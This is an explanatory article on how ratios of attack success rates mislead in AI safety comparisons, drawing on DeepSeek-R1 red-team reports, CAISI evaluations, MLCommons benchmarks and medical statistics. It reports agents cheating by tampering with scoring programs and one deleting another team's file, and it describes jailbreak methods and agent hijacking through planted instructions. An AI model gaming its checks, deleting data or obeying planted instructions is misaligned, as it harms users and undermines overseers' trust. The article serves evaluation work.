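# How ratios of attack success rates mislead when comparing the safety of AI models

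## What a safety multiple is and where it is used

Developers, security companies and government institutes test the safety of AI language models by sending them harmful requests and counting how often they comply. To compare two models, testers often divide one model's result by the other's and publish the ratio, which is called a safety multiple. For example, Enkrypt AI (2025), a company that sells security tools for AI systems, announced in January 2025 that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was "11x more likely" than OpenAI's model o1 to generate harmful content. Safety multiples can mislead because people can read them without knowing anything about the tests, and very different tests can produce the same multiple.

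### How testers arrive at the number

A safety multiple starts with a prompt set, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, such as requests for malware or for help planning a crime. Prompt sets can be small. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model on 30 malicious hacking requests.

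A tester can send each request unchanged or add an attack. A jailbreak is wording meant to get a request past the model's safety training, for instance by presenting it as part of a story. Agents, which are models that act through tools such as email or a calendar, also face agent hijacking. As CAISI describes it, an attacker plants malicious instructions in data that the agent may read, such as an email or a web page, to divert the agent from what its user asked for. Unlike in a jailbreak test, the attacker is someone other than the user.

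A judge decides whether the model's response is a failure, meaning that the model produced the unwanted behaviour. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or another language model. Cisco's researchers, who also tested DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, detected refusals automatically and had people verify the jailbreaks. In the GLM-5.2 study, CAISI used language models to grade the responses and reported the share they scored as "fully compliant".

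Judges make mistakes, which testers can measure with three rates. Suppose a model gives 100 responses, of which 10 are truly harmful. The judge flags 9 of those 10 and also 9 of the 90 harmless ones, so the tester would report 18 failures when there were 10. The judge's true-positive rate, the share of harmful responses that it flags, is 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it flags, is 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful, is 50%.

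The attack success rate (ASR) is the number of failures divided by the number of requests. Cisco defined it as the percentage of behaviours for which its researchers found a jailbreak. A tester who keeps trying will find more jailbreaks, so the rate depends on the attempt budget, often written *k*, which is the number of tries allowed before a request counts as resisted. A rate after one try therefore measures something different from a rate after ten. Testers must also choose which attack to use. For its hijacking test of GLM-5.2, CAISI picked from 31 public attacks the one that worked best on each model for each malicious task and each route of entry. It made the choice on a separate set of scenarios so that a lucky pick would not inflate the final count.

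An attack success rate is also an estimate of a true quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Here the estimand might be how often the model would fail across all the malware requests people would make. A rate measured on a few dozen requests can be well above or below the true one, so careful testers report a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated tests, usually 95%.

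The tester calculates the safety multiple last, by dividing one model's attack success rate by the rate of a reference model or group of reference models. The multiple still depends on every earlier step, from the wording of the requests to the judge's threshold, but readers can't see those steps in the number.

### Three ways to compare two rates

Take two invented models, each of which receives the same 100 harmful requests.

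| | Failed | Resisted | Total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Model B (reference) | 5 | 95 | 100 | 5% |

The multiple is the risk ratio, which is one rate divided by the other: 20% / 5% = 4. In a press release, it would appear as "four times more likely". The risk difference is one rate minus the other, or 15 percentage points, which means that model A produces 15 more harmful responses than model B for every 100 requests like these.

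The odds ratio is one model's odds of failure divided by the other's. A model's odds of failure are the number of requests it failed on divided by the number it resisted, or *p*/(1 − *p*) if its failure rate is *p*. Model A's odds are 20/80 = 0.25 and model B's are 5/95, about 0.053, so the odds ratio is 4.75. With small rates the odds ratio stays close to the risk ratio, because 1 − *p* is nearly 1 for both models. With large rates the two ratios diverge. If the models had failed on 80 and 20 requests, the risk ratio would still be 4, but the odds ratio would be 16 and the difference 60 points.

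The odds ratio has the convenience that it simply inverts, from 4.75 to 1/4.75, if we count resistance instead of failure. The risk ratio does not. Model A resists 80/95, or 0.84 times, as often as model B, and that figure alone does not show that model A fails four times as often. Odds are rare in press coverage of AI safety but appear in technical reports. On the scale that CAISI uses for overall capability, a gain of 400 points means that a model's odds of solving a task have increased tenfold.

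### DeepSeek-R1 and the number 11

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Eleven days later, Enkrypt AI published its press release, based on its *Red Teaming Report* (2025); red teaming is testing by simulated attack. The company ran five kinds of test on R1 and compared it with OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. For the "harmful output" test, its testers hid the harmful goal inside a story. They also had a more advanced method that repeatedly rewrote the prompt based on the model's responses. For the toxicity test, they gave the model half-finished sentences to complete. The last row of the table concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, though Enkrypt AI's queries for it covered chemistry, biology and cybersecurity.

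| Test | DeepSeek-R1's rate | Multiple against o1 | Against GPT-4o | Against Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 45% | 11 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Insecure code | 78% | 4.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity | 6.68% | 2.5 | 4.5 | none given; "almost toxicity free" |
| Bias | 83% | "similar" | "similar" | 3 |
| CBRN | 13% | 3.5 | 2 | 3.5 |

The press release gave one multiple per test. The reference model was o1 for harmful output and insecure code, GPT-4o for toxicity, Claude 3 Opus for bias, and both o1 and Claude 3 Opus for CBRN. Each choice gave the largest multiple available. (The list of headline findings gives the figures of 4.5 for insecure code and toxicity as 4.) Someone who saw only the list would learn that R1 is three times more biased than Claude 3 Opus, but not that o1 and GPT-4o did about as badly as R1 on bias. Those two American models must therefore also have given biased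 output in something like four tests out of five.

The text of the report doesn't give the number of prompts in any test, the failure rates of the three comparison models, confidence intervals, or the identity of the judge. It also doesn't say how many rounds of rewriting each model went through, so the attempt budget is unknown. The comparison models' rates can be estimated from the multiples. If R1 failed on 45% of the harmful-output tests and that was 11 times o1's rate, then o1 failed on about 4%. The same arithmetic gives about 7.5% for Claude 3 Opus and 18% for GPT-4o. But the number of failures can't be calculated without the number of prompts. For o1, 4% would be four responses out of 100 requests, or about forty out of 1,000.

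It is also hard to tell how serious a response had to be to count. Enkrypt AI says the insecure-code test checks for malware, but the sample it prints is a few lines of assembly code for a DOS program that stays in memory after it exits. Viruses used that technique, but so did many ordinary utilities. One sample proves little about the other responses, but the 78% would be easier to interpret if readers knew the judge's threshold.

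Cisco's test came out on the same Friday, with more detail disclosed. According to Fortune (2025), researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania sent R1 50 jailbreak prompts, and it failed on all of them, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, failed on 26%. That is 50 failures against 13, a multiple of 3.8. The other test gave a multiple of 11, even though R1's own failure rate was less than half as high there. The multiples differ because of the denominator, which was 26% for o1-preview in Cisco's test and about 4% for o1 in the other.

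Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) repeated Enkrypt AI's multiple for insecure code and named the reference model, o1, in the same sentence. TechRadar's *Experts warn DeepSeek is 11 times more dangerous than other AI chatbots* left o1 out of its opening line, which said R1 was 11 times more likely "to be exploited by cybercriminals than other AI models". Enkrypt AI's figure of 11 came from a comparison with o1 alone, on one of five tests. Its multiples for harmful output against the other two models were 6 and 2.5. TechRadar also treated a failure rate on a company's test prompts as a measure of real-world danger, which would depend on who uses the model, what they ask it for and what they could have found elsewhere. The article gave R1's 45% rate further down, but no rate for o1 to compare it with.

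### The US government's 12

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The best-known finding was that agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI judged to be DeepSeek's most secure model, were "on average, 12 times more likely" than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details, all in a simulated environment.

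NIST's announcement does not give the two rates behind the 12, but press accounts give some rates from the full evaluation. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for the American models, a multiple of about 9. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reported that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model in none. Neither outlet attached its figure to R1-0528, the model the 12 describes, so these rates show roughly how large the gap is but cannot be used to reproduce the 12. The phishing result has no multiple if the American model is the reference, because its rate is zero. CAISI must have averaged over tasks, models or both to get a single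 figure, and the result depends on how it did so.

For jailbreaks, NIST gave the rates themselves. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests and the American reference models to 8%. The ratio of these rates is also close to 12, so this result is easy to confuse with the hijacking one, which comes from a different test of a different weakness. The jailbreak rates also show that R1-0528 complied nearly every time, whereas the hijacking multiple doesn't show how often attacks succeeded. Ticong gave ranges for the jailbreak tests, 95 to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5 to 12% for the American ones. The multiple could be anything from 8 to 20, depending on which ends of those ranges are used.

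NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The rates here were much lower. Ticong put them at 5% of V3.1's responses in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2 to 3% for the American models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) repeated both the 12-times and four-times figures.

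### The same ratio as "N% fewer"

A company whose model has the lower rate can invert the fraction and advertise "N% fewer violations". If the other model fails *M* times as often, then N = 100 × (1 − 1/*M*). Enkrypt AI's 11 would become "91% fewer" in o1's favour, and CAISI's 12 would become "92% fewer". Large multiples give similar percentages, so going from 90% fewer to 99% fewer looks like a modest improvement even though the multiple rises from 10 to 100. Like the multiple, the percentage does not show whether violations fell from 50% to 5% or from 0.5% to 0.05%.

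When developers publish the counts, anyone can work out either form. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the developers' paper on the open-source model of the same name, gives the number of tasks next to each rate. On 194 openly malicious requests to agents, K2-Horizon refused fully in 58.2% of cases and GLM-5.2 in 71.6%. GLM-5.2 therefore failed to refuse fully 55 times and K2-Horizon 81 times, a difference of 32%. On 40 hijacking tasks, K2-Horizon refused fully once and GLM-5.2 nine times. One could truthfully report either that GLM-5.2 was nine times as likely to refuse fully or that it had only 21% fewer failures to do so (31 against 39). The developers also scored how severe each outcome was. GLM-5.2 gave the attacker actionable help in 18 of the 40 tasks and K2-Horizon in 25, so GLM-5.2 did so 28% less often.

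Those 18 tasks are 45% of the total. In CAISI's hijacking test, public attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2. The two teams used different scenarios, attacks and definitions of failure, so neither result refutes the other. But any multiple with GLM-5.2 as the reference model would be undefined in CAISI's test, because it would require dividing by zero, and unremarkable in the other test.

People who work with attack success rates disagree about how to use them to compare models. Defenders of multiples think the ratio between two models' rates in the same test is more stable than either rate alone, and more useful to someone choosing a model. The industry consortium MLCommons bases its safety grades partly on that idea. Others want absolute rates and differences, because only those show how many harmful responses a model would produce. The most sceptical view is that many attack success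 rates measure different things under the same name, so neither dividing nor subtracting them can show which model is safer.

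## The case for reporting multiples

Suppose a company is choosing between two models for its customer service chatbot. It doesn't know how many harmful requests people will send, but it expects about the same number whichever model it buys. If that number is *R* and the models fail at rates *p* and *q*, they will give *R* × *p* and *R* × *q* harmful responses. *R* cancels, so the ratio of the rates is also the ratio of harmful responses. On requests like those in the test, a model with four times the attack success rate will give four times as many harmful responses, however many requests people send. To turn a difference of 15 percentage points into a number of responses, the company would have to forecast *R*.

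Ratios are also informative when rates are already low. Cutting a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% removes nine tenths of its harmful responses, yet the risk difference is only 0.9 percentage points, the same as for a cut from 50% to 49.1%. Each cut prevents 9,000 harmful responses per million harmful requests, but 1,000 remain after the first and 491,000 after the second.

All this assumes that malicious users use both models equally. If one model is free to download and run without supervision, it may attract more of them than a model behind a monitored service. The ratio of harmful responses would then be larger than the ratio of attack success rates.

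### What cancels when we divide

A model's attack success rate depends on how many easy requests the safety test includes and how much harm the judge overlooks, and both are partly arbitrary. Under the right conditions, neither changes the ratio of two models' rates.

Say that model A fails on *a* of *n* requests and model B on *b* of them. If the tester adds *m* requests that both models refuse, the rates become *a*/(*n* + *m*) and *b*/(*n* + *m*). Their ratio is still *a*/*b*, while the difference shrinks to (*a* − *b*)/(*n* + *m*).

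Now suppose the judge flags the same share *s* of each model's truly harmful responses and never flags a harmless one. The measured rates are then *sp* and *sq*. Their ratio is still *p*/*q*, but their difference shrinks from *p* − *q* to *s*(*p* − *q*).

The table applies these changes to the invented models A and B.

| Test | Model A | Model B | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
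| Original 100 requests | 20% | 5% | 4 | 15 points |
| 900 requests added that both models refuse | 2% | 0.5% | 4 | 1.5 points |
| Judge misses half of the harmful responses | 10% | 2.5% | 4 | 7.5 points |
| 100 requests added that both models fail on | 60% | 52.5% | 1.14 | 7.5 points |

More generally, multiplying both rates by the same number doesn't change their ratio. For example, a stricter definition of harm that excluded two thirds of the successful attacks on each model would leave the ratio the same. Two laboratories could therefore report very different rates for the same pair of models and still agree on the ratio.

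The last row of the table shows a limit to this. Requests that succeed against both models add the same amount to each rate instead of scaling it, so the ratio falls towards 1. A judge's false alarms have a similar effect. The ratio is also reliable only if the judge misses the same share of harmful answers from both models. Testers shouldn't assume this, because one model may give harmful answers in plain steps while another surrounds them with disclaimers.

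### The argument from medicine

Medical statisticians have argued since at least the 1950s about whether to report ratios or differences, and they have far more data on the question than AI evaluators do. The baseline risk in a clinical trial is the risk among untreated patients, which varies between trials because some recruit sicker patients than others. Statisticians call a measure of a treatment's effect portable if it stays about the same despite that variation, so that a doctor can apply a published result to a different kind of patient. In comparisons of AI models, the reference model's failure rate corresponds to the baseline risk, and it varies between prompt sets.

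*Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the risk ratio carries over from one group of patients to another. Without treatment, about 200 in 1,000 patients with moderately high blood pressure would have a stroke within five years, against 15 in 1,000 patients with a milder form. Drugs multiplied the risk by 0.6 in both groups. The risk fell by 8 percentage points in the moderate group, so doctors would have to treat 13 of those patients to prevent one stroke. In the mild group it fell by 0.6 points, and they would have to treat 167.

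Deeks (2002), in *Issues in the selection of a summary statistic in meta-analysis*, examined 551 systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a medical question, to find out how common this pattern is. On average, risk ratios and odds ratios varied less between trials than risk differences did, and neither ratio was more consistent than the other. Deeks also looked at 114 meta-analyses, which pool the results of several trials, and found that treatments meant to prevent a bad outcome had the largest absolute benefit in the trials with the highest baseline risk, as we would expect if the risk ratio is roughly constant.

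Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison on 64,929 meta-analyses in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*. They used *I*², a statistic that estimates how much of the variation between trials is real rather than chance. By this measure, the risk difference was less consistent than the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses and more consistent in 10 to 15%. They offer this only as supporting evidence, since *I*² is often imprecise. They also cite earlier critics, who pointed out that the usual tests are more likely to detect inconsistency in risk differences than in odds ratios.

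Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, accepts the evidence in its handbook for reviewers. It generally recommends pooling trials with risk ratios or odds ratios, although it considers no measure best in every case. It also suggests converting the pooled ratio into absolute terms for a stated baseline risk. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for trial reports, recommends giving both ratios and absolute measures, partly because readers can overestimate an effect when the outcome is rare and they see only a ratio.

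### The objection that the risk ratio depends on baseline risk

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, want researchers to stop using the risk ratio and adopt the odds ratio. They start from an identity that links the two. If the baseline risk is *r* and the odds ratio is OR, then

risk ratio = OR / (1 + *r*(OR − 1)).

If the odds ratio stays fixed, the risk ratio must fall towards 1 as the baseline risk rises. Model A fails on 20% of requests and model B on 5%, which gives a risk ratio of 4 and an odds ratio of 4.75. On a harder prompt set where model B fails on 50% of requests, the same odds ratio would give a risk ratio of 1.65, and where it fails on 80%, 1.19. In 140,620 trials, Doi and colleagues found that risk ratios moved towards 1 as outcomes became more common, while odds ratios showed no such association.

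Risk ratios also have a ceiling of 1 divided by the baseline risk, because no rate can exceed 100%, as *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios* explains. The multiple can reach 20 if the reference model fails on 5% of requests, but only 2 if it fails on half of them. DeepSeek-R1 hit this ceiling in Cisco's test, where o1-preview's rate was 26% and no model could have received a multiple above R1's 3.8. CAISI's jailbreak result for R1-0528, 94% against 8%, was close to its ceiling of 12.5. The reference model's rate therefore largely determined both multiples.

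Other statisticians replied that the odds ratio isn't portable either. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Odds Ratio "portable" in meta-analysis?*, looked at 40,243 meta-analyses and found that in most of them odds ratios tended to be higher in trials with lower baseline risk. They suspect that no measure is portable. *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"* (Xiao, Chu and colleagues, 2021) called the original argument circular because it assumes a model with a constant odds ratio and then shows that it is constant in that model. Across 20,198 meta-analyses, the portability of both ratios depended on the setting.

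Doi and colleagues maintain in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022) that risk ratios and risk differences should be used only as a final translation to help readers. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on pooling trials, still cites their argument. Colnet and colleagues prefer the risk difference because it lets researchers adjust for fewer differences between two populations when they carry a result from one to the other.

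Which measure stays constant depends on how the harm comes about. I think this is the most useful idea in this debate for AI testing, and Colnet and colleagues illustrate it with Russian roulette.

The ratio of two models' attack success rates stays the same across prompt sets when the safer model blocks a fixed share of the harmful responses the other would give. Suppose model B is model A with an added filter that blocks three quarters of all harmful responses, whatever the request. A's rate is then four times B's on every prompt set, easy or hard. The ratio varies if A is instead B with a flaw that makes it comply with one in six of the requests B would refuse. This flaw cuts the refusal rate by a sixth on every prompt set, but its effect on the ratio depends on how often B fails. If B fails on 5% of prompts, A fails on 21%, about 4 times as many. If B fails on 50%, A fails on 58%, less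 than 1.2 times as many.

Real pairs of models differ in many ways at once, so testers can't assume this. In the two private tests of DeepSeek-R1 against versions of o1, the multiple varied more than the difference did. Cisco's test gave a multiple of 3.8 and a difference of 74 points, while Enkrypt AI's gave a multiple of 11 and a difference of about 41 points. The tests used different attacks and different versions of o1, so they are only weak evidence about whether multiples carry over from one test to another.

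### How MLCommons grades chatbots by a multiple

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, which uses ratios. MLCommons divides each system's failure rate, which it calls the score, by that of a reference system. The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and self-harm. According to MLCommons, the official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each category. A group of language models judges the responses.

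MLCommons builds the reference system from the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and relatively open weights, which people can download. It uses the worse of their two scores, both overall and in each category. This guarantees that at least two small, open models earn a grade of Good or better. The table gives the bands and the number of systems that received each grade in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the results page for version 1.0.

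| Grade | Condition | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Failure rate of 0.1% or less | 0 |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference rate | 4 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | 8 |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | 2 |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 1 |

Ghosh and colleagues chose this design because they wanted a single grade that a buyer without technical training could use to decide whether to adopt a system, and they wanted it to reflect what well-made, widely available models can already achieve. As small open models improve, the reference rate should fall and the same grade should become harder to earn. They also argue that the ratio reduces the effect of judge error. They tuned the judges to miss as little harm as possible, which produces many false alarms, but the reference system's score contains false alarms too. The ratio would help more if the judges' errors were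 misses, because false alarms don't cancel when one rate is divided by the other.

Choosing the worse of the two scores as the reference at least halved every multiple. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, was graded Very Good, so its failure rate was at most half the reference rate. Had MLCommons used the better score, any system graded Good with a failure rate above 0.75 times the old reference rate would have dropped to Fair or lower.

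To be graded Excellent, a system must fail on no more than 12 of 12,000 prompts, however the reference system performs. By setting this threshold, MLCommons concedes that a ratio can rank systems but can't establish that any of them is safe enough. If every small open model were dangerous, a dangerous chatbot could still be graded Good. The bands would also overlap if models became very safe. With a reference rate of 0.02%, a system that failed on 0.06% of prompts would qualify as both Excellent and Poor.

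MLCommons warns on its results page that a Good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk. But its guide to version 1.1, which keeps the same bands, describes Good as the "minimum acceptable level of safety" given the state of the art. A comparison with two other models can't justify that description without a separate argument that those models are acceptable.

### A difference for the gap under attack

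MLCommons uses both multiples and differences to measure resistance to jailbreaks. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft benchmark, version 0.5, that sends each model 1,200 ordinary harmful prompts and then the same prompts rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. It grades each model with the same multiples as before, but its headline figure, the Resilience Gap, is a difference, calculated as the share of safe responses without the attacks minus the share with them. In MLCommons's example, a model falls from 80% safe to 60%, a gap of 20 points. As a ratio of failure rates, the same result would be a multiple of 2.

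That example is close to the actual average. Across 39 text models, the share of safe responses fell under attack from 79.9% to 60.1%, and 35 received a lower grade. MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026, but its website still listed the draft in mid-2026.

Goel and colleagues also break the averages down by hazard, so we can do a small test of portability on AI data. The table converts some of their figures into failure rates.

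| Hazard | Without attacks | With attacks | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.1% | 36.8% | 25.7 points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Privacy | 14.9% | 36.2% | 21.3 points | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Violent crimes | 24.8% | 44.2% | 19.3 points | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.1% | 41.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Sexual content | 40.7% | 47.1% | 6.4 points | 1.2 | 1.3 |

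The risk ratio falls as the baseline rate rises, as Doi and colleagues would predict, but so does the odds ratio, as Xiao and colleagues would predict. Across all 12 categories, the risk difference is at least as stable as the risk ratio, and 11 of its 12 values lie between 15 and 26 points. These figures compare attacked models with unattacked ones, so they don't establish what happens when testers compare two models. They suggest, though, that evaluators should check whether the medical finding holds for AI models before relying on it.

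### When the case holds

The argument from equal use and the two cancellations don't depend on portability, but they do require both models to be tested with the same requests, attacks, attempt budget and judge. A factor cancels only if it applies equally to both rates.

Both models also need to fail many times. If model A fails 20 times and the reference model twice, the multiple is 10, and one more failure by the reference model would lower it to 6.7. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts help because even a 1% failure rate gives 120 failures.

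Finally, the judge must raise few false alarms. The judge in the draft jailbreak benchmark wrongly flagged 29.7% of harmless responses when checked against human labels. Goel and colleagues consider it too inaccurate for a finished benchmark, but they expect their grading method to compensate for the noise. Dividing by a reference rate can't compensate for it on its own, because the false alarms remain in both the numerator and the denominator.

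## The case for absolute rates and differences

Critics of multiples also borrow from medicine, but they care less about which statistic stays stable than about how people act on it. Someone told only that an outcome became "twice as likely" can't tell whether the risk rose from 3,000 in 20,000 to 6,000, or from 3 in 20,000 to 6.

### The contraceptive pill scare

In October 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot in a vein. It sent 190,000 letters to doctors, pharmacists and health officials and told the media, and many women stopped taking the pill. *Risk Communication*, by Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer, gives the figures behind the warning. About 6 in 20,000 women on the newer pills had a clot, compared with 3 in 20,000 on the older ones and 2 in 20,000 on no pill. Pregnancy raises the risk to 12 in 20,000, so a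 woman who stopped taking a newer pill to avoid a clot and then became pregnant doubled her risk.

The next year, abortions in the UK rose by 13,600, or almost 9%, after a period of decline. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) argues that there would have been no such panic if the committee and the media had reported the absolute increase. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, because every woman heard the same warning. We don't know how many would have stopped taking the pill after reading "3 more in 20,000".

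Experiments are better evidence. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 35 studies in which people saw the same health information in different formats. The table shows the effects of describing a treatment's benefit as a relative reduction ("cuts the risk by 50%") instead of an absolute one ("5% fewer people"). The effects are in standard deviations, which lets reviewers combine studies that used different scales.

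| Outcome | Effect of the relative format | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.02 | −0.39 to 0.43 |
| Perceived size of the benefit | 0.41 | 0.03 to 0.79 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.81 |

Health professionals responded much as everyone else did. Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues report in *Knowing Your Chances* that, in one experiment, 91% of Danish general practitioners would have recommended a drug after seeing its relative benefit, but only 63% after seeing the absolute benefit.

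The result for understanding is less clear. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, warns that relative formats reduce understanding. Cochrane's average doesn't support that warning, although its interval is wide enough to allow a moderate effect in either direction. None of the 35 studies measured what people then did. The comparisons in the table concerned the benefits of treatments, whereas "11 times more likely to produce harmful output" describes a danger. The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect multiples to make gaps between AI models look larger, but doesn't establish how much larger.

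Cochrane's reviewers also object that relative figures on their own don't allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms. Suppose a developer adds a filter that halves a chatbot's failure rate on harmful requests, from 2% to 1%, but raises the share of harmless requests it wrongly refuses by half, from 4% to 6%. In relative terms, both are changes of 50%. But if 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, the filter prevents one harmful response and causes 1,998 wrong refusals. The developer may still want the filter if that one response is dangerous enough, but needs the absolute numbers to decide.

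Researchers who accept all this still disagree about what to report. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, a longer article that *Knowing Your Chances* draws on, recommends absolute risks instead of relative ones. According to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, the CONSORT guideline for reporting randomised trials recommends giving both.

### Counting harm or counting refusals

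NIST reported jailbreak rates of 94% for DeepSeek's R1-0528 and 8% for the American reference models. If we treat every other request as refused, the refusal rates are 6% and 92%.

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 94 − 8 | 86 points |
| Compliant answers | 94 / 8 | 11.75 times as many from R1-0528 |
| Refusals | 92 / 6 | 15.3 times fewer from R1-0528 |
| Odds ratio | (94 / 6) / (8 / 92) | about 180 |

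The two multiples in the middle rows describe the same gap of 86 requests per hundred. They differ because the gap is divided by the smaller rate in each pair, which makes the multiple 1 + 86/8 for compliance and 1 + 86/6 for refusals. The same gap therefore produces a larger multiple when the smaller rate is closer to zero.

When an outcome is rare, the percentage change can be very different depending on whether one counts the people who have the outcome or those who don't. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer note that a woman who switched from the newer pill back to the older one would cut her risk of a clot by 50%. Among 20,000 women, the number without a clot would rise from 19,994 to 19,997, an increase of 0.015%.

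The odds ratio treats the two ways of counting alike because it is the product of the two multiples. If *p* is the higher failure rate and *q* the lower,

odds ratio = (*p* / *q*) × ((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)).

The odds ratio here is 11.75 × 15.3, or about 180. Counting refusals instead of successful attacks would change it to about 1/180, but would change only the sign of the risk difference.

But few people think in odds, and a journalist who saw an odds ratio of 180 might well write "180 times more likely". No model could be 180 times more likely to comply than one that complies 8% of the time. The risk difference has the same symmetry and is less likely to be misread in this way.

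The asymmetry matters because developers publish refusal rates as well as attack success rates, as K2-Horizon's did, and can choose whichever multiple makes their model look better. Multiples would at least be consistent with one another if every tester counted only harm, which is arguably the purpose of a safety test.

### The same model at 12.5 times and at 2 times

Even when a ratio compares only rates of harm, it can't exceed 1 divided by the reference model's rate. A model that fails on every request is 12.5 times as likely to fail as a reference model that fails on 8% of requests, but only twice as likely as one that fails on 50%. Readers are unlikely to guess that "twice as likely" in the second comparison describes the worst possible result.

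The risk difference has a ceiling too, though a less severe one, of 92 points for the first comparison and 50 for the second. The multiple for refusals has no ceiling. In Cisco's test, DeepSeek-R1 resisted none of the jailbreak prompts, so calculating either the multiple for refusals or the odds ratio would require dividing by zero, while the difference is 74 points.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

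On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. No attacker is involved, so the results aren't attack success rates, but the arithmetic is the same. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

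The tracker's front page gives average cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The other rates in the table come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the launch.

| Models compared | Cheating rates | Multiple for cheating | Difference | Multiple for honest runs |
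|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 4.1% and 0.8% | 5.1 | 3.3 points | 1.03 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.0% and 0.8% | 10 | 7.2 points | 1.08 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Neon | 50.9% and 8.0% | 6.4 | 42.9 points | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 | 62.8% and 50.9% | 1.2 | 11.9 points | 1.3 |

The cheating rates differ by similar multiples in the first and third comparisons. But on tasks like Gray Swan's, a company would avoid 33 cheating runs in every 1,000 by replacing Claude Fable 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and 429 by replacing Grok 4.7 with Gemini 4 Neon.

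Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Grok 4.7, the switch in the last row, would avoid 119 cheating runs in every 1,000. That is more than three times as many as the first switch would avoid, even though the first switch has a multiple of 5.1 and the last row's multiple looks negligible. With Grok 4.7 as the reference model, no multiple could exceed 2.

### When a small difference matters

Defenders of ratios can answer that a difference of 3.3 percentage points may matter a lot, and that progress among very safe models barely shows up in differences. If a billion people use a chatbot and one in 10,000 of them sends it a harmful request each week, cutting the chatbot's failure rate from 1% to 0.1% prevents 900 harmful responses a week.

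This is a good reason not to dismiss small differences, but it isn't a reason to prefer multiples. The 900 is the difference multiplied by 100,000 harmful requests a week. The multiple would still be 10 if people sent only ten.

Gray Swan also measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with biological weapons. The rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. That difference of 3.3 points is the same as the gap in cheating between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Almost anyone would worry more about the weapons gap, but that judgement has to come from outside the statistics. Ranking the two gaps by their ratios would put the less dangerous one first, because the ratio is 5.1 for cheating and only 2.1 for weapons.

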